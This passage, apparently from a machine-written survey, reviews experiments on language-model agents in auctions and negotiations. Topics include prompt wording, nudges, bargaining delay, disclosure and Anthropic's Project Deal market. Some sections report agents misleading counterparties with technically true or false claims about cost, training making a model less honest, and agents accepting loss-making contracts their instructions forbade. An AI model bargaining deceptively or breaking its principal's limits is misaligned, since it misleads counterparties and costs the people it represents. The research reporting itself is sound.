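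An auction can be designed so that no winner pays more than the item is worth, even if bidders are cursed. In the wallet game, if the seller may not subsidize the buyers, the best such auction sells the wallets only when the losing bidder's wallet holds at least $50. The winner assumes that this wallet holds $50 on average, and so cannot have overestimated it. The drawback is that three quarters of auctions end without a sale, because both wallets hold at least $50 in only a quarter of cases.

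## How the wording and layout of a task change the decision

An agent can bid badly because it misunderstands the auction's rules, because it miscalculates, or because it calculates the right bid but submits a different one. The fix depends on the cause. For example, a clearer description of the rules won't help an agent that multiplies badly, nor will a calculator help one that uses the wrong formula.

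A bid alone rarely shows why an agent made a mistake. If an agent values an item at $30 and bids $20 in a second-price auction with three bidders, it may have mistaken the auction for a first-price one, in which $20 would be the best bid, or made an arithmetic error. Researchers can distinguish these causes by changing how they present the task while keeping its rules the same, and by reading what the agent writes before it bids.

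### A sealed bid described as a clock

Both people and most large models bid closer to their values in a clock auction than in a sealed second-price auction. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022) found that people also bid closer to their values when the instructions merely describe the sealed auction as a clock auction. Shah and colleagues tested this on language models in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, the September 2026 version of *Learning from Synthetic Labs*. The prompt told bidders to treat their bid as the price at which they would automatically drop out of a rising auction, but they still submitted one sealed bid and the winner still paid the second-highest bid.

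| Model | Deviation, standard wording | Deviation, clock wording | Bids within 2% of value, standard | Bids within 2% of value, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.8% | 6.2% | 28% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8.1% | 7.1% | 28% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.0% | 9.3% | 62% | 37% |

The new wording roughly halved GPT-4o's underbidding and the deviation of the open model Gemma 3 27B, which fell from 26.3% to 13.5%. Claude 3.5 Haiku's one-point improvement is doubtful. Its bids went from slightly too high on average to slightly too low, and far fewer of them matched its value. The improvement is also smaller than the difference between its two results with the standard wording, 8.1% here and 9.7% in the main experiments.

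Shah and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.0 Flash did not improve because most of its bids were already close to its value. That could explain why it did not improve, but not why its deviation almost doubled. A description that helps one model can evidently confuse another, so a principal would have to test the description on the model that will bid.

### One habit for three payment rules

GPT-4o tends to bid somewhat below its value, at 82% of value in first-price auctions and 88% in second-price and third-price auctions. This cannot suit all three payment rules, and its bids are furthest from optimal in third-price auctions.

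With three bidders, the winner of such an auction pays the lowest bid. Suppose both rivals bid k times their values, which are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and M. An agent that bids k × z wins if both rivals' values are below z, which happens with probability (z / M)². In those cases, the lower of the two values is z / 3 on average, so the agent's average profit is

(z / M)² × (v − k × z / 3).

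This is highest at z = 2v / k. In equilibrium the agent also bids k times its own value, so z = v and k = 2. The equilibrium bid is therefore twice the value.

An agent with a value of $30 should therefore bid $20 in a first-price auction, $30 in a second-price auction and $60 in a third-price auction. Using GPT-4o's percentages, it would bid $24.60, $26.40 and $26.40. If values range up to $49 and the rivals play the equilibrium strategy, the third-price bid of $26.40 earns $1.54 on average, while a bid of $60 earns $3.75.

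Zhu and colleagues looked for the source of such errors in 21,990 short plans that models wrote before acting. When a plan for a sealed second-price bid named an amount, the bid almost always matched it (correlation of 0.97 to 0.99), so the mistakes were already in the plans. The most common plan was to bid a little below value to keep a profit margin. This appeared in 66% of GPT-4o's plans for first-price auctions, 68% for second-price and 60% for third-price.

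Bids were furthest off, by $5.51 on average, when the plan did not relate the bid to the agent's value. Gemma 3 27B wrote three-quarters of its plans this way, usually describing its bid as cautious or conservative. However, a plan is not a complete record of how a model reached its bid, and an AI judge that relabelled a sample of the plans agreed only moderately with the keyword searches used to categorise them.

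### Added explanations and instructions

Zhu and colleagues then changed the text accompanying the second-price rules and measured how far bids were from value on average. Their results combine GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B.

| Change to the prompt | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|
| Sets out what happens if the bidder wins and if it loses | $3.20 | $1.29 |
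| States that the bid decides whether the bidder wins, not what it pays | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| States that all bidders are rational and know this of one another | $3.16 | $2.13 |
| Asks for the worst case of each possible bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Rewords the payment rule as a "price to win" | $3.20 | $3.55 |
| Asks what the other bidders will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| Tells the bidder to be averse to risk | $3.20 | $4.71 |

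The two most direct explanations of the payment rule reduced errors in all four models, but both reductions fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for testing twenty changes at once.

Asking the agent to think more was less useful. The question about rivals drew its attention to something that doesn't affect the best bid in a second-price auction, though the question might help in auctions where the best bid depends on what rivals do. The instruction to avoid risk made bids worse even for a cautious principal, whose best bid is still the item's value.

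The agent's written plans were a poor guide to whether a change to the prompt had worked, so a principal who judged the prompts by them would have picked the wrong one. Asking for the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed it from 2% to 43% but did not measurably improve the bids. Bids did improve with the statement about winning and paying, although none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point.

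Explanations also helped when models ranked four schools, a task without prices. In this task, a student rejected by one school moves on to the next on her list, so she does best by ranking the schools in her true order of preference. The models put 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order. Telling them that a rejection only sends a student to her next choice reduced this to 0.2%, while asking them to think one step ahead raised it to 7.8%.

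The newer models that Zhu and colleagues tested already bid almost exactly their values, so there was little room for explanations to improve their bids. But some still bid less accurately when the second-price rule was described using a "price to win", defined as the highest bid by any other player, which the winner would pay. Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from $0.12 to $2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected.

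In 145 plans, most of them for this wording, Claude Sonnet 5 derived the equilibrium of a different auction. It usually concluded that it should bid two-thirds of its value, as in a first-price auction. It had misread the rules, so doing the arithmetic with a calculator would have led to the same bid.

### Errors in choosing from a menu

The menus of Khaleti and colleagues leave little room for misunderstanding, because the prompt even gives the formula for average profit. Suppose the value is $100 and the menu has three bids:

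| Bid | Profit if it wins | Chance of winning | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $40 | 0.3 | $12 |
| $70 | $30 | 0.5 | $15 |
| $80 | $20 | 0.7 | $14 |

The agent should bid $70. If it bids $80, it may never have calculated the profit for $70, or may have miscalculated the profit for $80 as $16. It may also have run out of tokens after calculating the $12 and $15 figures, or written down all three figures correctly and still answered $80.

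Khaleti and colleagues used a program to sort wrong answers into these four groups. The table covers the eBay menus with exactly 768 tokens of reasoning. The shortfall is the calculator's share of the best possible profit (98.1%) minus the model's share, and the other columns divide that shortfall by cause.

| Model | Shortfall in percentage points | Best bid never valued | Miscalculated | Cut off | Best bid passed over |
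|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3.1 | 2% | 5% | 44% | 48% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 15.2 | 5% | 2% | 11% | 82% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.5 | 15% | 0% | 63% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.4 | 34% | 4% | 39% | 23% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.5 | 20% | 3% | 59% | 18% |
| Granite-3.2-8B-Instruct | 8.4 | 11% | 22% | 6% | 61% |

The Qwen3 models mainly needed more tokens. An instruction to finish with a list of every option's profit made Qwen3-8B's lists too long for the 768-token limit, so the model captured 44% of the calculator's advantage over answering without reasoning, down from 66%.

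When Phi-4-mini-reasoning stated a choice in its reasoning, that choice was the best bid 94% of the time, but its final answer was the best bid only 55% of the time. Reasoning models normally write a marker when they finish reasoning, and the main experiment asked for the answer before that marker. Inserting the marker first doubled Phi's share of the calculator's advantage, from 42% to 84%. Four other models gained 5 to 14 percentage points, and Qwen3-4B gained nothing. Much of Phi's apparent failure therefore came from how the experiment extracted its answer, and a company could make the same mistake in its own bidding software.

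Neither remedy helped Granite-3.2-8B-Instruct much. It usually stopped reasoning before 768 tokens, and it often didn't choose the best bid even when the marker was in place. It was also the only model for which arithmetic errors caused a large part of the loss.

### When a calculator is enough

A calculator can find the best bid when the value, the possible bids and the chances of winning are all known and the principal values every dollar equally. It avoids arithmetic errors, never runs out of tokens and does not favour the highest bid. A second-price auction with a private value requires no calculation, because the best bid is the value itself.

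However, the calculator's answer depends on the accuracy of its inputs. If a platform states the chance of winning with $80 as 0.8 when it is really 0.7, the calculator puts the average profit at $16 and picks $80 over $70. The bidder then earns $1 less on average than it would have by bidding $70. Platforms may have little reason to correct such an error, because they earn more from higher bids.

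When a decision involves more than a calculator can handle, an operator can still use a calculator to correct the bids that conflict with the agent's own profit figures. Correcting only the 20% of bids with the largest conflicts achieved 89% of the calculator's advantage on average, compared with 74% for correcting bids chosen at random. Khaleti and colleagues did not test whether an agent given a calculator would use it reliably.

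### Defaults, suggestions and highlighted information

Online shops also choose which option to preselect, what to recommend and which details to show first. Behavioural economists call such features nudges when they steer a choice without removing options. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) compared people with 14 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model played roughly 300 to 340 games for each combination of nudge type and prompt style.

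In the game, the player chooses one of several baskets of prizes. A table shows how many points each prize is worth but hides how many of each prize a basket contains. The player can reveal these hidden numbers one at a time, usually for 2 points each. In an example from *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), an earlier version of the study, there are five baskets and the prizes are worth 1, 3, 8, 17 and 1 points. Revealing how many 17-point prizes each basket contains takes 10 points and gives the player most of the information that matters for the choice, while uncovering the whole table takes 50.

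Some models spent far too many points on information. In games without a default, GPT-4o Mini often uncovered entire rows or columns and earned 143 points on average, less than the 150 from choosing at random. GPT-3.5 Turbo made the opposite mistake of rarely uncovering anything and earned 146. People earned 161 and GPT-5 earned 167, while the best strategy earns about 184.

In the default condition, the default was the basket with the most prizes, regardless of their value. People chose this basket 51% of the time when it was not the default and 88% when it was. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini took the default every time. Because the default was often a good basket, nearly all models scored 175 to 179 points, about the same as people. One could not tell from these scores that some models would have accepted any default, including one that a seller had chosen for its own benefit.

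The game picked the suggested basket at random, so suggestions exposed this weakness. When a suggestion came after the player's first choice, people switched to it 25% of the time, while many models switched 42% to 77% of the time. With suggestions, most models earned between 137 and 166 points, while people earned 171 to 174. A few models resisted suggestions too strongly; o3-mini accepted only 7% of late ones.

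To highlight one prize, the game deducted 1 point instead of 3 for revealing its numbers. When that prize was not the most valuable, people looked at it first 57% of the time, compared with 95% for GPT-5 Mini and 100% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Looking there first is weaker evidence of a mistake, since the smaller deduction is a real reason to look.

GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were still susceptible to these three nudges, but did not differ significantly from people on any of them. GPT-5's resistance depended on how much it reasoned. It chose the default 99% of the time at minimal reasoning effort, but less often than people did at medium effort. In the default games, low effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort, and medium effort cost over 100 times as much. The extra cost may be worth paying for a large purchase, but not for thousands of small ones.

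More reasoning doesn't protect agents against every nudge. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested agents that operate a graphical interface. Without a nudge, they chose the target product about half the time. Preselecting that product raised the rate to 92% for agents without reasoning and 86% for agents with high reasoning. However, reasoning made agents more susceptible to a nudge based on social influence.

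Layout can also improve decisions. In another version of the basket game, Cherep and colleagues revealed six numbers for free at the start. In one condition all six were random, and in another a model of human decision-making picked three of them to be as useful as possible. The selected numbers raised people's average score from 163 to 175, o3-mini's from 168 to 180 and GPT-5's from 172 to 180. GPT-4o Mini's average stayed between 130 and 138 in every condition.

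A company can arrange its own purchasing system this way, but it does not control the layout of a seller's website. It could have ordinary software copy the offers into a plain table, without defaults or recommendations, before the agent sees them. These experiments did not test that remedy, and an agent could still favour an option because of its position in the table.

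## Bargaining with hidden costs and values

Bargainers have to agree on a price themselves, rather than have an auction's rules set it from their bids, and the time they take may cost them money. In the earlier example, the bicycle is worth $80 to the buyer and $50 to the seller. A benchmark for bargaining has to predict what price between $50 and $80 they will agree on and how soon.

### Alternating offers with known values

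In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out such a benchmark for two sides who know each other's values and take turns making offers until one accepts. The discount factor, d, is the fraction of a gain's value that remains after one round of waiting. With d = 0.9, $10 in the next round is worth $9 now.

Suppose both sides have the same discount factor, and let x be the share of the surplus that a side gets when it proposes. A responder who rejects the offer becomes the proposer one round later and gets x, which is worth d × x now. The proposer therefore has to offer d × x and has no reason to offer more. It keeps the rest:

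x = 1 − d × x, or x = 1 / (1 + d).

The responder gets d / (1 + d). With d = 0.9, the proposer gets 52.6% and the responder 47.4%. The bicycle's surplus is $30, so the price is $65.79 if the seller makes the first offer and $64.21 if the buyer does. The responder accepts the first offer because waiting would bring nothing more, so no surplus is lost.

Unequal patience makes the division lopsided. *Information Bargaining* (2025) gives the general formula, in which the proposer's share is 1 minus the responder's discount factor, divided by 1 minus the product of the two factors. If the buyer's factor is 0.9 and the seller's is 0.4, the buyer gets 0.6 / 0.64, or about 94%, when making the first offer, while the seller gets only about 16% when doing the same.

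### Delay as a signal

Now suppose the seller's reservation price is either $50 or $70, and only the seller knows which. If the buyer also knew, the two would split the surplus evenly, at a price of $65 or $75. A seller with a reservation price of $50 gains $15 at a price of $65 and $25 at $75, so it has a reason to claim that its reservation price is $70, and the buyer has a reason to doubt that claim.

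Waiting can make the claim credible. With d = 0.9, a gain of $25 is worth $16.40 after four rounds of waiting and $14.76 after five. A seller with a reservation price of $50 would rather take $15 at once than wait five rounds, so a seller who waits that long must have a reservation price of $70. By then, the delay has reduced the value of the $10 surplus to $5.90.

Offers reveal information too. A seller who offers the bicycle at $65 can't have a reservation price of $70. Careful bargainers therefore choose offers partly for what the other side will infer from them.

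Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both sides have hidden values, may walk away, and will misstate their values whenever that benefits them, generally no bargaining rules can guarantee every worthwhile deal. Some delay is therefore rational, and testing an agent fairly requires working out how much.

### Supply contracts between nine models

Liang and Xu built such a test on a 2015 model of supply contracts. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer retails it for $60. Demand averages either 80 or 40 units, and only the buyer knows which. The two sides negotiate a quantity and a total payment. The best quantity equals average demand, because an unsold unit and a missed sale each reduce the surplus by $30. At that quantity, the surplus is about $2,161 with high demand and $961 with low demand. A buyer with high demand can gain by pretending that demand is low, because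 the seller then expects a smaller surplus.

The prompts gave both agents the profit formulas, the two demand distributions, both discount factors and the limit of ten rounds. They included instructions to maximize discounted profit and never accept a loss, but did not specify which contract to offer. In each turn, the agent sent a formal offer or answer with a message, and wrote its reasoning privately. In the main experiment, each model bargained against a copy of itself, for a total of 2,160 negotiations.

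In equilibrium, if the buyer opens, the seller accepts the first offer. If the seller opens, a buyer with high demand accepts, while a buyer with low demand makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in round two. Agreement therefore takes 1.25 rounds on average.

| Models | Agreement | Rounds | Surplus before delay | Surplus after delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
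| GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| All nine | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Equilibrium | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% |

An example shows how a high agreement rate can hide such a loss. Suppose two agents split a surplus of $1,000 evenly in round three, after two rounds of waiting. If both have a discount factor of 0.9, the deal is worth 1,000 × 0.9² = $810. If the buyer's factor is 0.4, it is worth

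500 × 0.4² + 500 × 0.9² = 80 + 405 = $485.

The agents agreed and chose the best contract, yet more than half of its value is gone.

A company that compared models by agreement rate or by surplus before delay could therefore choose badly. Qwen3-Max and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash both reached 98.7% of the surplus before delay. But Qwen3-Max took 3.75 rounds and kept 50.8% after delay, while Gemini 2.5 Flash took 2.45 rounds and kept 79.3%. A high agreement rate was also easy to achieve, because every negotiation had a profitable contract and the agents never had to recognize when no profitable deal existed.

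Liang and Xu attribute the extra rounds partly to sellers' opening offers, which averaged 60.5 units, midway between the two sensible quantities and unsuited to either kind of buyer. But negotiations took about as long when the buyer opened (2.97 rounds) as when the seller did (2.99), so the sellers' ignorance can't explain much of the delay. The prompt may have contributed. Both agents read in it that the proposer gets a larger share than the responder, which gives a responder a reason to reject an offer and make its own.

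The agents responded to the cost of delay, but too weakly. They took 3.39 rounds on average when both discount factors were 0.9, and 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4. When Liang and Xu removed discounting from the prompt, the average rose to 4.02. GPT-5.2 did better with more reasoning. Between low and high effort, its average fell from 2.95 rounds to 2.53, and the share of the surplus it kept after delay rose from 70.7% to 78.5%.

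Whether a principal would lose a third of the surplus depends on how much value the deal loses each round. Two agents can exchange offers in seconds, and few contracts lose 10% of their value in that time, so the 95.4% figure is more realistic if nobody has to approve the offers. A discount factor of 0.9 makes sense if there is a one-in-ten chance that the other side drops out before each new offer, or if every round waits for a manager's approval. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure as a stress test.

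### Contracts signed at a loss

Nearly all the loss-making contracts that the weakest group accepted came from its two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B. Delay does not explain these contracts. One side made a loss in 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's agreements and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's, compared with 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.7% for Qwen3-32B and zero for the other five models.

In one case, a buyer with low demand offered $2,400 for 40 units and wrote that this left a small profit. Its expected revenue was $2,161, so its expected loss was $239. In another, a seller offered 45 units for $900 and said this covered its costs, which were $1,350. Misjudged revenue accounted for 79% of the errors, probably because a buyer has to estimate sales from uncertain demand, whereas a seller only has to multiply two numbers.

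The prompts had forbidden such contracts. Liang and Xu recommend that a program check the profit before the agent can sign, which is easy when the company knows its own costs and demand forecasts.

### Patience, developers and the division of surplus

In theory, the more patient side should get most of the surplus. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes more than 25 million eBay negotiations between people, in which more patient buyers got lower prices. The language models also got a larger share when they were more patient, but their splits were closer to even than theory predicts. Buyers with a discount factor of 0.4, facing sellers with a factor of 0.9, got 40% of the surplus instead of the predicted 13%. With the factors reversed, buyers got 71% instead of 91%.

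The division of the surplus also depended on who had developed the model. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, buyers got 40% on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Qwen3-Max buyers got 91%, but that figure reflects a weak seller at least as much as a strong buyer. As a seller against GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max kept only 27%. Of these three models, Gemini 3 Pro did best against the other two, with 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller.

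When agents could exchange only numbers, the agreement rate fell to 96.4% and surplus before delay fell to 92.8%. GPT-4o-mini buyers' share rose from 40% to 64%, while Gemini 3 Pro buyers' share fell from 54% to 50%.

Liang and Xu also tested giving an agent a different discount factor from its principal's. In theory, a buyer who appears less patient gets a worse deal, and a drop from 0.9 to 0.7 should have cut the buyers' share from about half to a quarter. Their share instead stayed at 51%, and deals closed sooner, after 3.09 rounds rather than 3.39. For a patient principal buying through GPT-5-mini, understating its patience was worth an average of $234. That estimate is probably too high, because they chose the best of three settings after seeing the results. They also told the seller the false discount factor, which a real buyer might not be able to do convincingly.

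### Informed agents that earn less

Liang and Xu did not test how the same agents bargain when nothing is hidden. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) made that comparison in *Used Car Salesbots?*, with cheap goods such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. For a kilogram of rice, for example, the seller's reservation price was between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00. In each of up to six rounds, both agents named a price and sent a message. They traded at the midpoint as soon as the buyer's price reached the seller's.

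Two agents that knew both reservation prices still bargained for 2.8 to 4.6 rounds on average, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 took about 4.6 rounds whether both sides knew both prices or neither knew the other's. Waiting cost nothing before the sixth round, so bargaining this long was not a mistake, but it suggests that models haggle partly out of habit and not only to uncover hidden values.

When only one side knows both prices, theory predicts that that side will get most of the surplus. An informed seller, for instance, can hold out for a price just below the buyer's limit. All five models showed the opposite result.

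| Model | Uninformed buyer's share | Uninformed seller's share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

The opening offers explain why. In about two-thirds of trials, the uninformed agent opened with a price the other side could not accept. If the seller's limit for the rice is $1.90, an uninformed buyer might start at $1.50. A buyer who knows the limit starts near $1.90, which leaves less room to bargain. The informed agents also conceded more.

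Misleading the other side did not make up for this either. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the agents' honesty from 0, for outright lies, to 4. Informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. One Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller presented $1.95 as a fair price just 1% above cost, although its reservation price was $1.29. When the researchers trained the small model Qwen3-8B to earn more from bargaining, it got better deals but became less honest.

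The theoretical prediction comes from games with somewhat different rules, so the gap between theory and behaviour is only approximate. Agreement was again easy because the buyer's limit was never below the seller's, and deal rates were between 97.5% and 100%.

### Equal totals from different offers

Total gains can also hide how agents bargain. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models. Each player began with ten chips of every colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player had private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. Each group had nine turns to propose a trade.

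Qian and colleagues also wrote a Bayesian agent for this game. It assigns a probability to every set of values the other players might have, and discards sets that conflict with the trades those players accept or reject. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain.

Suppose such an agent values blue chips at $0.20 each. If it asks for $0.65 worth of green chips per blue chip, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of the other two players values blue chips highly enough to accept, so its expected gain is 0.63 × 0.45 = $0.28. If it asks for only $0.35, the chance rises to 92%, but the expected gain falls to 0.92 × 0.15 = $0.14. A good strategy can therefore involve frequent rejections.

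With three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and GPT-4o (May 2024 version) achieved 62%. Across the three versions of the game, the Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80% and Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42% to 45%.

People and GPT-4o reached similar totals with different offers. People tended to propose trading one chip for one, while GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for, sometimes five for one, and other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted. GPT-4o also committed chips early and then lacked them when better trades came up.

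One player's concession is another's gain, so generosity does not reduce a group's total gains. It would cost a principal money if the agent faced a tougher opponent, but Qian and colleagues never mixed people, language models and Bayesian agents in one group, so they did not measure this loss. Keeping the groups separate also favoured the Bayesian agents, which assume that others accept any profitable trade. Their own copies do, but human players may turn down a profitable trade that seems unfair.

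Both language models are now more than two years old, but newer models were not always better at this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini could not reliably propose valid trades.

### Opening offers and general ability

Many of these experiments build on NegotiationArena, a platform that Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) introduced in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*. In its best-known game, a seller with a cost of 40 bargains with a buyer who would pay up to 60. GPT-4 was the best buyer, with an average price of 41. GPT-3.5 wrongly treated its cost as its target price in 20% of games. Two papers from December 2025 tested whether newer models bargain more rationally.

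In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) reran the games with six newer models and concluded that better general reasoning had not removed anchoring, the undue influence of the first number mentioned. They measured where the seller's opening offer and the final price fell between the two reservation prices. The rank correlation between these two positions was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 means identical ordering. Sellers also favoured round numbers, especially 50, whatever their costs.

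The correlations are weak evidence of a bias. In Rubinstein's equilibrium, the opening offer is the final price, so rational agents would also show a perfect correlation. Rescaling the prices can also create a correlation by itself. Suppose sellers always open at 50 and settle at 45. The opening offer then has no influence on the price, but both numbers shift together when the researchers rescale them by the same reservation prices. With the ranges in this experiment, the correlation would be above 0.9.

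Changing the opening offer is a better test. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) did this for the sale of a camera. When the seller opened at $520 instead of $550, Gemini 1.5 Pro paid $432 on average instead of $445, and Gemini 1.5 Flash paid $476 instead of $481. The effect is modest, and both models date from 2024. A lower opening price might also signal a lower cost, in which case a rational buyer should respond to it.

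Ríos and colleagues also found that the models did not converge on one way of bargaining. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did well as a seller and poorly as a buyer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. In an ultimatum game with counteroffers, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an average of $83 out of $100 against GPT-4.1 mini. Dominating an opponent in this way may harm the weaker side's principal, but it is not irrational. Theory does not predict convergence either, because bargaining games with hidden reservation prices can have many equilibria.

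In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared how models and people bargain over the sale of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000, while GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole surplus. GPT-4o mini's typical price stayed at $225,000 when one side was under time pressure or had better alternatives, even with a full description of the house.

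The prompts may be responsible for much of this. The printed prompts for the scenarios with unequal positions give the buyer a target price of $225,000, which is also the seller's limit, so a buyer that insisted on this price was following its instructions. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but they tested only four small OpenAI models, too narrow a range to support that conclusion.

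In the supply-contract experiment, which covered a wider range of models, more capable models were clearly better at the parts of bargaining that have a calculable answer, such as choosing the quantity and avoiding a loss. They did not reach agreement sooner or reliably get a larger share against another developer's model.

### Disclosure and models of late 2026

If hidden values were the main obstacle, revealing them should improve the results. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In one game, a buyer and a seller exchanged up to six messages about a single item. They learned either both exact values or only whether a profitable price existed.

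Erdogan and colleagues scored each negotiation by

4 × (buyer's gain) × (seller's gain) / surplus²,

which is 1 for an even split and 0 if there is no deal. For the bicycle, a price of $65 scores 1 and a price of $75 scores 4 × 5 × 25 / 900 = 0.56. With exact values, GPT-6 Sol averaged 0.83 instead of 0.71, but GPT-5.1 dropped to 0.57 from 0.77, and Grok 4.7 to 0.17 from 0.71. If every negotiation ended in the same split, a score of 0.17 would mean that one side got about 96% of the surplus.

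However, a low score is not necessarily a failure. The sixth message can only accept or reject, so the side that opens also makes the last offer. When both sides know the values and neither loses anything by waiting, the opening side can demand almost all the gains from the deal in equilibrium. Grok 4.7's lopsided deals may therefore be closer to the equilibrium than GPT-6 Sol's even ones, and they leave the favoured principal better off than an even split would.

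Disclosure reduced the gains from trade more in a market with three buyers and three sellers, where everyone named a single, final price at the same time. Suppose a seller with a cost of $50 faces a buyer with a value of $80. If each knows the other's figure, the seller may ask $75 and the buyer may bid $55, so they don't trade and lose a $30 surplus. If they know less, the seller may ask $60 and the buyer may bid $70, and they trade at $65. When traders knew only how the others ranked, copies of Claude Opus 5.5 realized 94.6% of the possible gains and copies of Grok 4.7 realized 97.4%. When they knew the exact figures, these shares fell to 64.1% and 62.1%.

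The effect was different again when two agents bartered two kinds of goods. Learning the other side's exact values, not just which good it preferred, raised realized gains from 72.1% to 85.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 68.9% to 79.0% for GPT-6 Luna. But GPT-6 Sol's gains fell from 97.7% to 90.8%, as it made more counteroffers that increased its own gain but reduced the total. A marketplace that changes its disclosure rules to help one model's users may therefore make trading worse for another's.

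## When a stronger agent negotiates against a weaker one

Most of the bargaining experiments so far paired a model with a copy of itself. In a real market, a shop may use a large, expensive model while its customer relies on a small one that runs on a phone. The customer's agent may then pay $75 for a bicycle that a better agent would have got for $60. It may also break the customer's limit and pay $90 when she allowed at most $80.

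### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for second-hand goods that the company ran for a week in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees in the San Francisco office, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in Slack without consulting anyone.

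Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In Runs B and C, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Anthropic honoured only the deals in Run A, but participants didn't learn this until they had answered a survey about all four runs.

Run A produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, but Opus represented everyone in it. The evidence on unequal agents therefore comes from Runs B and C, whose deals were not carried out. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. In another, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked $40 for it and accepted $35.

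Opus agents made mistakes too. One looking for a bicycle announced in its first post that it had up to $100 to spend.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. The two price estimates compare the same items across all 782 deals in the four runs. Their p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly $0.30 to $5.10 for sellers and $0.50 to $4.40 for buyers, so the size of the advantage is much less certain than its direction. The average price was $20.05, so each effect is about 12% or 13% of that.

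Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own deals. If Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, the estimates may overstate how much better they bargained. A raw comparison of average prices is even less reliable because the averages cover different goods. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers.

The two price effects almost cancel out. By these estimates, an item would sell for only 23 cents more between two Opus agents than between two Haiku agents, so better bargaining mostly moved money from one colleague to another. It is unclear whether Opus also increased the amount of trade. Two extra deals per person is a lot, since the average participant in Run A took part in about 5.4. But Run A, where everyone had Opus, had fewer deals than the average of the other three runs (about 199). Some of the extra deals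 in the mixed markets may have been ones that Haiku agents missed.

### Whether the losing side noticed

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction, rated on another seven-point scale, was 0.22 points higher with Opus, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.378).

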